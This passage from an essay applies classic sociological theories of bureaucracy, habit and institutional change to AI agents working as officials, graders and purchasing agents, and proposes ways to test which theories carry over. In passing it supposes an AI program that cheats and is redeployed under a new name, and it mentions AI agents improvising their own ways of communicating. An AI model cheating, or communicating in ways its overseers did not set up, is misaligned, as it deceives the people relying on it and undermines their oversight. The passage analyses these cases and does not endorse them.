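Weber compared the official to a cog, but real officials have always had some discretion. A clerk may accept a form that arrives a day late, and a police officer may refuse to fire on a crowd. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. AI officials that their government can control would be closer to Weber's cog than any human clerk has been. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such officials will not take bribes, build up power of their own or disobey out of conviction.

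But replacing officials with AI might not make a bureaucracy harder to destroy. Weber thought officials kept it running partly because their livelihoods depended on it, and software has no livelihood to protect. A ruler could close or redirect an automated ministry with little resistance from inside. Citizens would find the ministry harder to do without, because fewer of them would know how to do its work. Obedient software would therefore make a bureaucracy harder for the public to challenge and easier for whoever gives the orders to control. Weber's claim that it matters who is at the top would become more important.

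### Habits without a childhood

Theories that rest on habit and meaning apply less easily to AI systems. In Bourdieu's account, teachers favour the manners they grew up with. A program has no upbringing, but one trained on essays that teachers have already marked could learn to favour the same pupils. The school would then still sort children by class, but for a different reason. If someone noticed the bias, the school could retrain the program much more easily than it could change the habits its teachers grew up with.

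The difference matters more in the same theorists' accounts of how change begins. The students of 1968 in Bourdieu's account and the challengers in Fligstein and McAdam's all wanted something the existing order denied them. An AI system indifferent to status would not compete for it, though training could give a system a similar motive. If AI systems copy people's habits but not their grievances, a theory that correctly explains an institution's stability could still be wrong about what would disrupt it.

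Ostrom's fishers had a lasting stake in being trusted. An AI system's operator can delete a program that cheats and start another under a new name, so a fine or a bad reputation has little effect unless it falls on the operator. Luhmann's theory needs the least adjustment, because he already treated people's thoughts and feelings as outside society.

### Testing what carries over

A theory of human groups doesn't necessarily apply to AI agents just because they behave similarly. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the behaviour of people in disasters to two incidents in which AI agents improvised ways of communicating. Simon warns that a borrowed concept is worth using only if it adds distinctions or expectations that a plain account of agents cooperating on a task would not. Several agents might reach the same solution because groups in their position tend to, but they might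 also do so because of shared training or similar instructions.

If AI purchasing agents at ten companies choose the same supplier, the companies may be copying one another, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory might suggest, or the agents may have made the same choice without any contact because they all run on one model. A researcher could test this by giving some of the agents different models and hiding the other companies' choices from half of them. If the agents that can't see the other choices still converge, copying isn't the explanation.

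Such tests are much easier to run on AI systems than on people. An engineer can usually restore software to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a human official. A ministry could give the same thousand applications to three models and to a group of its own officials, and compare the decisions. Vallinder and Hughes's donor game is a reason not to assume that the three models would decide alike.

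If the results do differ, the choice of model matters a great deal. A ministry that puts one model in ten thousand posts has, for many purposes, given them all to the same official, and an update to the model would replace every occupant overnight. Even if the ministry's work never depended on which clerk held which post, it might now depend heavily on the few people who train the model and decide when to change it.
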